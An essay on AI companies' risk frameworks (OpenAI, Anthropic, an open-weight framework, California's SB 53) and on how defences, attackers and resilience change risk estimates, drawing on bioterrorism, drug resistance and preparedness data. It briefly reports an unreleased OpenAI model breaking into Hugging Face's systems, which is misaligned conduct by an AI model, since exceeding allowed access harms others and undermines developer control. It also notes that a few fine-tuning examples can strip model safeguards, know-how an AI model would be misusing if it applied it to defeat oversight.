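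OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a High and a Critical capability threshold for each tracked danger. It requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

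According to The Decoder, OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. Google's clause lacks this condition, so OpenAI's is stricter on paper. The condition may be hard to apply, because a company would have to show that relaxing its safeguards made no difference to attackers who could already use the rival's model.

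In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI also believed that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November the company had introduced safety cases and safety reviews, both before a model moves from research to staff use and before its public release.

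OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one rule that depends directly on conditions outside the model. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and cites the current security of internet infrastructure as one reason. If that infrastructure were harder to break into, the same model might need less isolation.

### Marginal risk and existing defences

The Google and OpenAI clauses about rival models are simple versions of a marginal-risk analysis. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had set out a fuller method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which they designed for open-weight models. It has six steps:

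1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

A hypothetical phishing campaign shows why estimates of harm should include defences both with and without the model. Suppose criminals send 100,000 malicious emails, filters block 95% of them, and 4% of the people who receive the rest click on the link, which gives 200 victims. If a language model makes the emails more convincing and raises the share who click to 6%, there are 300 victims, an increase of 100. An assessor who ignored the filters would expect an increase of 2,000.

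The fifth step covers the possibility that the model also weakens the filters. If they now block only 90% of the emails, 10,000 get through and the number of victims rises to 600. In this example, weakening the filters adds more victims than improving the writing does, and a test of how persuasively the model writes would not measure that effect.

Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research on several kinds of misuse was too incomplete to establish how much risk open models added. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools and other models. The companies have also adopted the method selectively, with clauses that compare a model with its rivals but do not require anyone to examine defences such as filters, vaccines or screening.

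### Ten small increases

Comparing each release with the one before can hide a large increase in risk. If each new model raises the risk by 5%, ten releases raise it by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

| Number of releases | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 9 | 5% | 55% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 5% | 165% |

A rule that blocked any model adding more than 10% to the previous level would let all twenty through, while one that capped the total rise at 50% over the starting level would stop the ninth. Better countermeasures could offset the increase, but they would have to cut the unprevented share *u* by about 39% to bring expected harm back to its starting level after ten releases.

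Competition can produce the same escalation. One company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second cites it to justify releasing a slightly more capable model, and the first then cites the second. Each may be right that its own release changes little. Anthropic tried to prevent this in 2023 by leaving other companies' language models out of its baseline. For new biological and chemical weapons, version 3.4 of its policy still uses a fixed comparison with what a team could have done with only the best AI models of 2023.

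Fixed baselines become more artificial over time because researchers can forbid a comparison group to use recent models but cannot remove what its members have already learned from them. Withholding a model also protects few people if attackers can download an equally capable one. For both reasons, a company deciding whether to withhold a single model is better guided by comparing it with current alternatives. But a government deciding whether to restrict all developers, or how much to spend on countermeasures, needs to know the total increase in risk since a fixed date.

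Anthropic now requires itself to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and still relies on the argument that its own models add little marginal risk, it must also explain how its models compare with competitors', what benefits justify continuing, and what it has done to warn the public. When that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. Mowshowitz praised the August 2026 report for covering both absolute and marginal risk. Publishing both figures would make gradual escalation easier to notice, but would not stop it.

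### A threshold that moves with society

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, gives society's response a more formal place than any of the company policies above. It is the work of Concordia AI, an organisation concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They assess a release on four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when anyone can download the model |
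|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment (E) | Where people use the model, and under what rules and oversight | Uses become more varied and harder to supervise |
| Threat source (T) | The people, errors or model behaviour that could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability (C) | What the model can do without added safeguards | Testers must consider what a skilled team could get from it by further training |
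| Societal resilience (R) | How well society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders can use the model too |

A release crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. So, as Tse and colleagues write, the same capability can fall on either side of the threshold "depending on the resilience of the receiving society". Similarly, the ranking of the invented diseases A and B depended on treatment coverage. The four dimensions also resemble the expected-harm product, with resilience covering most of what *u* represents. But Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a formula or a separate test for each dimension.

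One argument for setting lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for models that a company hosts is that the developer cannot monitor or recall an open-weight model. A professional team can remove its safeguards once and share the result, so ordinary users do not need the skill to do so themselves. Further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Removing hazardous material from the data before training has proved more durable, though a user can still supply the missing information later.

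The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. The developer may release it fully in the green zone, should restrict or stage the release in the yellow zone, and should suspend the release in the red zone. Staging gives defenders time before the release becomes irreversible. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. The company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the parameters only after completing its safety evaluations.

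Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release, so it is more credible when it accepts stricter thresholds for open-weight models. Its framework is less convincing where it leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes this worse. Open release removes one countermeasure, since the developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

Tse and colleagues also address gradual escalation only in part. They acknowledge that small increases can add up and recommend periodic reviews, but they set no limit on the total. They call for the most intensive testing and an outside audit when a release exceeds the best closed models, but only lighter checks when it is well below them. As closed models improve, an unchanged open model would qualify for lighter checks even if no hospital or software maintainer had become better prepared.

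The framework has no scale for measuring resilience. Tse and colleagues mention public education, cybersecurity and DNA screening, but they don't specify how much of each would justify a higher threshold. Two assessors who agreed completely about GLM-5.3's abilities could therefore put it in different zones because one had more confidence in the world's hospitals. Raman and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict.

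### Who judges a worldwide release

An open-weight model is released into many societies at once. Suppose that, if nobody responded, a release would add 500 deaths a year in each of three equally large countries, and that an assessor considers up to 250 added deaths a year per country acceptable.

| Country | Share of deaths prevented | Added deaths per year | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
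| Well prepared | 90% | 50 | Yes |
| Partly prepared | 60% | 200 | Yes |
| Poorly prepared | 10% | 450 | No |
| Average of the three | 53% | 233 | Yes |

The release is acceptable on average and in two of the three countries, but not in the third. Tse and colleagues do not say who should decide which of these results to act on. By default the developer decides, although it probably knows little about clinics and software repair in most of the countries its model will reach.

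Governments can each keep their own list of classified pathogens to account for differences between countries. This works because a government can control which laboratories on its territory hold a microbe. It has much less power over an AI model file that anyone can copy, and none over an attacker who uses the file abroad. The harm may also fall on a third country, where neither the developer nor the attacker is based.

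Applying the limit to the least prepared country would protect everyone, but it seems too strict for modest harms. One country's weak email filters could keep people everywhere from using a model for medicine or teaching. The strict rule is more reasonable for a pandemic, because an outbreak that one country fails to contain can spread to others. A developer could therefore apply the limit to the average country for scams and to the least prepared country for biological weapons.

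A company with a product to release still should not make the choice between the two. Governments know more about their own response capacity than developers do, even though the existing indicators of it are imperfect, and they could give developers estimates. Tse and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel that calls for shared, standardised risk thresholds. Such thresholds would not settle which country's preparedness to count, but they would at least require governments to decide this openly and before a particular release.

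### The definition of harm in California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

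How many people an attack kills or seriously injures depends partly on the response. Suppose an attacker uses a model's help to expose 500 people to a toxin. If the city has the antidote in stock, 5% of them (25 people) die or are seriously injured, compared with 30% (150 people) if it does not. Only the second attack exceeds the law's limit, though the model gave the same help in both. A developer that releases a model worldwide cannot choose where an attack happens, so it should not assume the city will have the antidote.

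The law excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that chatbots run on. A company therefore cannot excuse its model's answers by showing that a rival's model gives the same ones. This rule resembles the baseline Anthropic chose in 2023 and protects against escalation better than Google's clause does.

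SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by the harm caused, but companies set their own capability thresholds for detecting it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate document. Anthropic's 2023 policy had defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a far higher bar than California's.

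### Outside criticism and review

Critics have focused on whether the frameworks bind the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies professionally, accuses Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. He also objects that its legal compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. In an exchange reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defends both the RSP and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility.

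Calvin is right that the promise is weaker, because the company can decide for itself when to pause and when to resume. But the original promise depended on safeguards for ASL-4 and above that Anthropic had not defined, so outsiders would have struggled to enforce it. The November 2026 pause shows that the company will sometimes slow down without a binding commitment, but it doesn't show that the company would do so if a rival were about to overtake it.

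Independent review is growing but remains partial. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined only the section on the automation of research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR (2026) published its assessments of both the original text and the planned revisions, so readers can see what changed. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request a review at other times. It did not request one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

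Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to be expert in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities and free of conflicts of interest, but not to know about epidemics, hospitals or emergency planning. These qualifications may be enough for reviewing a section on automated research. For a section on biological weapons, Anthropic could add an epidemiologist to check what level of public-health response its estimates assume.

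## How attackers and defenders change the risk being assessed

The expected-harm product represents a countermeasure's effect as a fixed estimate. This is reasonable for earthquakes, which strike the same places however strong the buildings are, but less so for deliberate attacks, because attackers learn about defences and plan around them. Microbes also evolve resistance to drugs, and people may behave differently once they feel safe.

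### Attackers who choose their target

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, a branching diagram that traces an attack from a terrorist group's decision to act, through its choice of agent and target, to the number of casualties. Dozens of experts estimated how likely terrorists were to make each choice. The contractor, Battelle, combined these probabilities with estimates of the harm. Engineers had developed this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, for accidents at nuclear power plants.

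At DHS's request, the National Research Council reviewed the department's bioterrorism risk assessment. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), criticised mathematical mistakes, models more detailed than the data could support, and the treatment of terrorist behaviour. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a separate commentary by five members of the review committee, explained that the assessment treated a terrorist's decisions like an earthquake or a reactor failure. The committee thought the analysis should calculate the probability of each choice instead of taking it from experts at the start.

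Parnell and colleagues' comparison with the attacks of 11 September 2001 is less convincing. They argue that experts would have given small probabilities to attackers choosing the World Trade Center and using aircraft as weapons, so the risk would have looked insignificant. But an assessor adds up the expected losses over all scenarios, so the total can be large even if each exact scenario adds little. An assessor would make a more serious mistake by leaving the probabilities for all other targets unchanged after one target is protected.

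Many US agencies used a simpler formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability (in a narrower sense than the UN's) is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its terms and cannot show how best to divide a budget. Suppose a stadium holds 10,000 people on half of all days and is empty on the rest, and terrorists attack only on full days, with a 0.02% chance of an attack on each. The average daily chance of an attack is 0.01% and the average crowd is 5,000, so multiplying the averages gives an expected 0.5 people exposed per day. The true figure is 1, because the attackers choose days when the stadium is full. The expected-harm product has the same weakness if an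 assessor calculates it from averages.

Choosing between targets causes a larger error. Suppose a successful attack would kill 100 people at a port or 80 at a railway station, and an attack on either succeeds half the time. An assessor who thinks there is a 70% chance that terrorists choose the port and a 30% chance that they choose the station gets:

**expected deaths per attack = 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 80 = 47**

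New protection then cuts an attack's chance of success at the port to 10%. If the odds of attacking each target stay the same, expected deaths fall to 7 + 12 = 19. But attackers who want to kill as many people as possible would have chosen the port before, with 50 expected deaths, and will now choose the station, with 40. Against them, the protection prevents 10 expected deaths per attack, instead of the 28 calculated with unchanged odds.

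The government could instead divide the same 40 percentage points of protection between the two sites. If it cuts an attack's chance of success to about 27% at the port and 33% at the station, the expected death toll is about 27 at either site.

| How the attackers choose | No new protection | All protection at the port | Protection at both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed odds of 70/30 | 47 | 19 | 27 |
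| Best target, aware of the protection | 50 | 40 | 27 |
| Best target, unaware of the protection | 50 | 10 | 27 |

An assessor who trusts the fixed odds would put all the protection at the port, which is the worse plan against attackers who know about it. Cox recommends a two-level calculation to avoid this. The defender works out the attackers' best reply to each possible plan, then chooses the plan that does best against the reply to it.

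Attackers may also learn things that the defender does not know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine two attack plans that would each kill a million people if successful. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. The government can prepare heavily for one plan, reducing the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the attackers will choose plan B, so the government prepares only for that. But if the attackers can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that they will learn it would fail and switch to A. Preparing only for B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while preparing for both saves 576,000.

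DHS (2008) replied to the committee that its experts had already considered terrorists' aims and abilities when they estimated the probabilities. It also commissioned a poll of seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. According to the reply's attachments, five agreed that probabilistic assessment and event trees were useful for terrorism, and the other two wanted to supplement these methods, not replace them. The poll's organisers, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, accepted that experts must reassess the probabilities whenever defences change. The reply makes a good case for using expert estimates to rank present dangers. But to choose between defences, DHS would have to reassess the probabilities for each option before spending the money, which is close to what Cox proposed.

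Real offenders do not always move to the next target. The criminologists Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made specific crimes harder to commit. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of 574 observations, and in 27% the benefits spread beyond the project. A burglar who acts on impulse may be easier to discourage than a group that plans for months, so the figure of 40 deaths at the station is better treated as a cautious assumption than as a forecast.

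Users of AI can switch models more easily than terrorists can switch cities. Puri (2026) found in *Small models, big threats* that the model size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns, and found that attackers could run nearly all of them on consumer hardware with small open models. Lowering regulatory computing thresholds would not solve this, because ordinary business and academic uses often need more computing power than the attacks do. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that small models can carry out every campaign. If they can, safeguards on a large model will prevent less harm than a test of that model alone suggests.

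### Drugs that lose their effect

Countermeasures can become less effective even when nobody is trying to defeat them. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply, so it gradually becomes less effective as people use it. WHO reported in October 2025 that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotic treatment. In its South-East Asia and Eastern Mediterranean regions, the figure was about one in three. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that WHO monitored. These figures may be somewhat too high for countries where doctors send samples to a laboratory mainly when the first treatment has failed.

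Resistance can reverse a ranking of diseases. The invented Disease A kills 30% of untreated patients, and treatment prevents 90% of deaths. If a share *r* of infections resists the drug and 90% of patients receive it, the death rate is:

**death rate of A = 0.30 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − r))**

With no resistance to the drug, Disease A's death rate is 5.7%. If one infection in six is resistant, the rate is about 9.8%, almost the same as the 10% for Disease B, which is untreatable. Once more than about 18% of infections are resistant, A is again the deadlier disease, even though as many patients receive the drug as before.

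An attacker could also choose a resistant strain. The only engineered agent in the 2006 DHS assessment was anthrax resistant to several drugs, and a stockpile of the usual antibiotics might be of little use against it. An assessor therefore needs to know which strains a stockpile covers as well as how many doses it contains.

Other countermeasures lose effectiveness for different reasons, or not at all. Immunity to smallpox has declined because people stopped vaccinating, not because the virus changed. A software fix keeps working against the flaw it repairs, but an email filter can become less effective as criminals change their messages.

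### Complacency after success

The *preparedness paradox* is the idea that when precautions prevent a disaster, people conclude that the precautions were unnecessary and stop paying for them.

Japan's experience with whooping cough is strong evidence that this can happen. In 1974 nearly 80% of Japanese children had the vaccine, and the country reported only 393 cases and no deaths. Reports of deaths after vaccination then frightened parents, and rumours spread that children no longer needed the vaccine. By 1976 only about 10% of infants were receiving it. An epidemic in 1979 caused more than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths. Fear of side effects was the immediate cause of the fall in vaccination, but parents would probably have weighed that risk differently if whooping cough had still been common.

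Political incentives may have a similar effect. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending but not for preparedness spending. This gives politicians little reason to pay for prevention, whether or not earlier prevention worked. CGSR, a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wrote in 2026 that the White House's interest in leading on biosecurity had repeatedly surged and collapsed over nearly 30 years and six administrations.

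But interest can fade for reasons other than success. The US government cut money for pandemic vaccines in 2025, even though COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans and the danger was obvious. Success can also lead to stricter protection, as it did with the containment rules for poliovirus. The paradox seems to be a real tendency, but one with exceptions. Assessors can allow for it by asking who will pay for a countermeasure in five years.

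### Risk-taking under protection

Protection may also encourage people to take more risks, an effect called *risk compensation*. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because safer cars led people to drive more dangerously and kill more pedestrians. But a later study of American states, published by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav in 2003, found that seat belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving.

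The PROUD trial tested a drug that prevents HIV infection. Researchers in England randomly assigned 544 men to start the drug immediately or a year later. The men knew which group they were in, so those taking the drug could change their behaviour. A larger share of the immediate group reported sex without a condom with ten or more partners. Rates of other sexually transmitted infections did not differ significantly between the groups, and new HIV infections were 86% lower in the immediate group. That figure already includes the effect of any extra risk-taking. An assessor who has only a laboratory estimate of a drug's effect would have to allow for behaviour separately.

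If a safeguard halves the harm from each exposure, people would have to double their exposure to cancel the benefit completely. This is unlikely for most drivers but quite possible for an AI company. Suppose better safeguards halve the chance that misuse of a model succeeds, and the company then uses that added protection to release a more capable model, which doubles the chance again. The risk is back where it started. This may be a sensible choice if the new model is useful, but the company should not also say that the safeguards lowered the risk.

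### Whether growing investment favours attackers or defenders

The same technology often helps both attackers and defenders. Writers on security call the relative ease of attack and defence the *offence–defence balance*. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed that this balance can change even if both sides increase their investments equally. In its models of ground invasions and of searches for software flaws, growth in investment first helps attackers and later helps defenders.

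For software, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find *x* of them at random. The defenders have missed a share 1 − *x*/100 of whatever the attackers find, so:

**flaws that only the attackers know = x × (1 − x/100)**

Suppose a system has 100 flaws. If attackers and defenders each find 10, the attackers have about 9 that the defenders have missed. That number rises to about 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to about 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. It rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, and falls later because the defenders have found most of the flaws the attackers could use.

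The model treats a flaw as harmless as soon as defenders find it, but repairs take much longer. A realistic version therefore needs a term for the share *r* of found flaws that defenders repair. Attackers can then use *x* × (1 − *r* × *x*/100) flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders repair all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders repair 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 10 |
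| 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 90 | 9 | about 58 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 |

If defenders repair 40% of what they find, the balance never turns in their favour. The turning point comes at *x* = 50/*r*, which falls before both sides have found everything only if defenders repair more than half of what they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the related objection that the eventual gain for defenders depends on companies investing in defence.

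Garfinkel and Dafoe also describe how AI could help defenders sooner. If both sides use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, leaving attackers with fewer that nobody else knows about. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, while programmers keep writing new code. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) concludes that the net advantage from AI in cyberattacks is not predetermined and will vary between tools. That seems right, because a bank that repairs nearly everything and a water company that repairs very little are in different columns of the table.

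### Four conditions and their application to pathogens

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to make growing investment help attackers first and defenders later:

- A full defence at any one point stops an attack there.
- With enough investment, defenders can fully defend every point.
- At lower levels of investment, attackers can find points that defenders have covered too thinly.
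- An attack does little harm if it fails at every point, but real harm if it succeeds at any one.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. A ship cannot surround itself with a wall of interceptors, and some interceptors always miss, so doubling both the attacking missiles and the interceptors roughly doubles the number of hits on the ship.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later research. Vaccines and drugs for particular diseases also seem to fail the second condition, since defenders would need one for every microbe an attacker might choose, including new ones. Protection that works against many microbes, such as masks and filtered indoor air, is more likely to meet the condition, because governments would have to cover a countable number of people and buildings instead of every possible pathogen.

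Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND also concluded in August 2025 that biology currently favours attackers, according to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. Moulange reports in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that four of the group's five main asymmetries favour malicious use. Pathogens copy themselves, while factories have to make every dose of vaccine, and one vial of pathogen costs far less than billions of doses. An attacker can also choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens and try again after a failure.

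Better AI may not remove these advantages. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) point out in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* that AI could still speed up detection and decisions during an outbreak.

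None of this shows that biology favours either attack or defence in general. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that the balance is specific to each conflict, with its own attacker, defender and aims. In the essay's example, a country has a contagious weapon but does not use it for fear of infecting its own people. If a neighbour seals the border to keep out invaders, the disease becomes less likely to spread back, so the country is more tempted to use the weapon. A vaccine available only to the attacking country could have the same effect, while one available to every country would make the weapon less useful. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests spending less effort on deciding which side the balance favours and more on moving it towards defence. This is good advice for funding research, but a company deciding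 whether to release a model still needs to know whether defenders can keep up.

### Publishing weak points

Keeping a strong defence secret helps when another target is weak. In the example of the port and the station, attackers who do not know about the port's new protection still go there, and expected deaths are 10 instead of 40. If every target is strong, publicity may be better because it can persuade attackers to give up. In Brown and Cox's example, attackers who could test both plans would learn 28% of the time that neither would work.

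Publishing a weakness can help attackers, but it can also lead to a repair. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire about when openness improves security. Publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws in software are hard to keep secret and programmers can fix what others find. An army gains little from publishing the locations of its land mines, because it can learn little from outsiders. By this reasoning, a public list of DNA manufacturers that do not screen orders would be risky unless governments could quickly make those manufacturers start screening.

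Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. DHS originally classified its 2006 bioterrorism assessment as secret, and Battelle left all quantitative results out of slides that the public might see. When the review committee reported errors in the mathematics, DHS replied that all but one were misunderstandings and that the remaining one had not affected the results. Readers with access only to the declassified parts had little way of knowing who was right.

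The same difficulty affects assessments of AI and biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes some of the uncertainty about AI's real effect to confidential evidence and bans on testing. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and the general conclusion, and show the details only to reviewers with security clearance. Whoever is responsible for a weak defence should also be told about the weakness before the public is. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, so the reviewers' income should not depend on the company or agency being assessed.

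### Methods that allow for reactions

The National Research Council's committee proposed three kinds of model to replace fixed attack probabilities. In one, the government invests in defences that attackers can see, the attackers choose an attack in light of them, and the government responds with the resources its earlier investments have provided. Analysts solve this model backwards, so the calculation includes response capacity from the start. They work out the best response to each attack, then the attack that does the most harm despite that response, and finally the investments that make this worst attack least harmful.

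DHS objected that models of this kind assume attackers know which choices will do the most harm. Biological attacks involve many complicated steps, and even the government's own models could not always predict the results. An analyst would need to know what the attackers *expect* each choice to achieve, and DHS had no such data. Terrorists may also have aims other than killing as many people as possible. This is a good objection, but it also applies to expert estimates, because experts have to guess what the attackers believe and want.

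Brown and Cox suggest *robust optimisation* when analysts don't know what the attackers know. Analysts list every set of attack probabilities that fits the evidence, and choose the defence whose worst expected loss across those sets is smallest. Protecting both the port and the station is the robust choice, because it keeps the expected toll at 27 whatever the attackers know. The method works less well if analysts include very unlikely attacks with enormous losses, because defending against them can take up most of the budget.

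No model can calculate the effect of an attack that its builders have not imagined. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) notes that most analysts before the First World War failed to foresee how far machine guns and barbed wire would favour defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect an increase in existing abilities, such as finding more software flaws, to be easier to predict than a new form of attack.

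Scenario exercises can help with unfamiliar events. Officials work through a detailed story of an attack or outbreak and decide what they would do at each stage. Exercises can reveal that two agencies are relying on the same ambulances, or that nobody has authority to close a laboratory. However, an exercise does not show how likely its story is, and it can prepare people too narrowly. An exercise built around the Zaire species of Ebola, for example, would not have exposed how poorly Congo was prepared for the Bundibugyo species.

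Red teams are groups that an organisation asks to attack its own defences. They give the most direct evidence of how people get around a safeguard, because they can change tactics when one fails. A successful attack shows that a weakness is real, but a failed one doesn't show that the defence is sound, since the team may have lacked the time, skill or money of a determined attacker. A red team also cannot release a pathogen to find out how hospitals would cope. After repairing the weaknesses its red team found, a company should commission another test, because real attackers will look for any that remain.

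## Measuring a society's capacity to respond

In 2020 COVID-19 strained almost every health service in the world, testing them in a way no exercise or red team could. Months earlier, experts had scored nearly every country's preparedness. Comparing those scores with the deaths that followed is the best test so far of whether anyone can measure response capacity in advance.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

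The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019. It uses public information to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment. The last covers wider conditions such as government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure. Under WHO's separate Joint External Evaluation, countries volunteer to be reviewed for gaps in their defences.

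The United States had the highest score in the Global Health Security Index and then fared badly in the COVID-19 pandemic. Early comparisons between countries also cast doubt on the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger EU countries and Britain, those with higher scores had more COVID-19 deaths per person at first.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and territories much more thoroughly, up to September 2021. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died, since a country can be good at preventing infections and bad at treating them. They first adjusted both figures for conditions that a government cannot quickly change, such as season, altitude and income for infections, and age, income and body weight for the fatality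 rate. Age alone explained about 47% of the variation in fatality rates.

The researchers then tested 28 other factors one at a time. The Global Health Security Index, the Joint External Evaluation and their components had no meaningful association with infection or fatality rates. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low preparedness scores, but their adjusted infection and fatality rates were also low.

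Trust predicted infection rates much better. If the association is causal, the world would have had about 40% fewer infections if every country had matched Denmark's level of trust between people, and about 13% fewer if every country had matched its level of trust in government. Trust had no clear link with fatality, which makes sense if it works mainly by making people more willing to keep their distance and get vaccinated. Countries where people distrust one another also tend to have more corruption and inequality, and a comparison between countries cannot easily separate the effects of the three. The 40% figure is therefore not a forecast of what a trust-building campaign could achieve.

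### Correcting for age

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable result for the index in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. For each of 183 countries, they divided excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number there would have been if people had died of COVID-19 at the same rates as Americans of the same age. A ratio above 1 means a country did worse than the United States would have with the same age structure.

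An example with two hypothetical countries, each with a million people, shows why this matters. The reference death rate in the example is 1 in 1,000 for people under 65 and 20 in 1,000 for people 65 and older.

| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 65 or over | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected deaths | 5,750 | 1,950 |
| Actual excess deaths | 4,600 | 3,900 |
| Ratio | 0.8 | 2.0 |

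A country with an older population can have more deaths than a younger country and still do far better once age is taken into account. Richer countries tend to have both older populations and higher preparedness scores, so a comparison that doesn't adjust for age makes preparation look useless or even harmful.

Before the age correction, countries with higher scores had slightly more excess deaths, with a correlation of 0.11 that could easily be due to chance. After it, they had fewer, with a correlation of −0.39, which means the index accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries. The risk environment category on its own accounts for about 35%. After a further adjustment for income, a score 10 points higher was associated with a ratio about 0.42 lower, a useful difference given the world average of 1.79.

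### Why the studies disagree

The 2023 study corrected for age and under-reporting, which helps to explain why it found a link and so differs from the earliest comparisons. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries also recorded infections and deaths more completely, which made them look worse than countries that missed most of theirs. But the corrections don't explain why the 2023 study differs from that of Bollyky and colleagues, who had already made both with estimates from the same source, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle.

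A likelier reason is that the two teams measured different outcomes. Suppose that good preparation cuts infections by 15% and the share of infected people who die by 15%. Either effect alone might be too small to stand out among 177 countries, but together they cut deaths by 28%, which is easier to detect. Excess deaths also include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full, and preparation may have prevented some of those deaths. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for smoking, air pollution and several other conditions before testing the index, while the later study adjusted only for age and income. None of the papers establishes how much each difference contributed.

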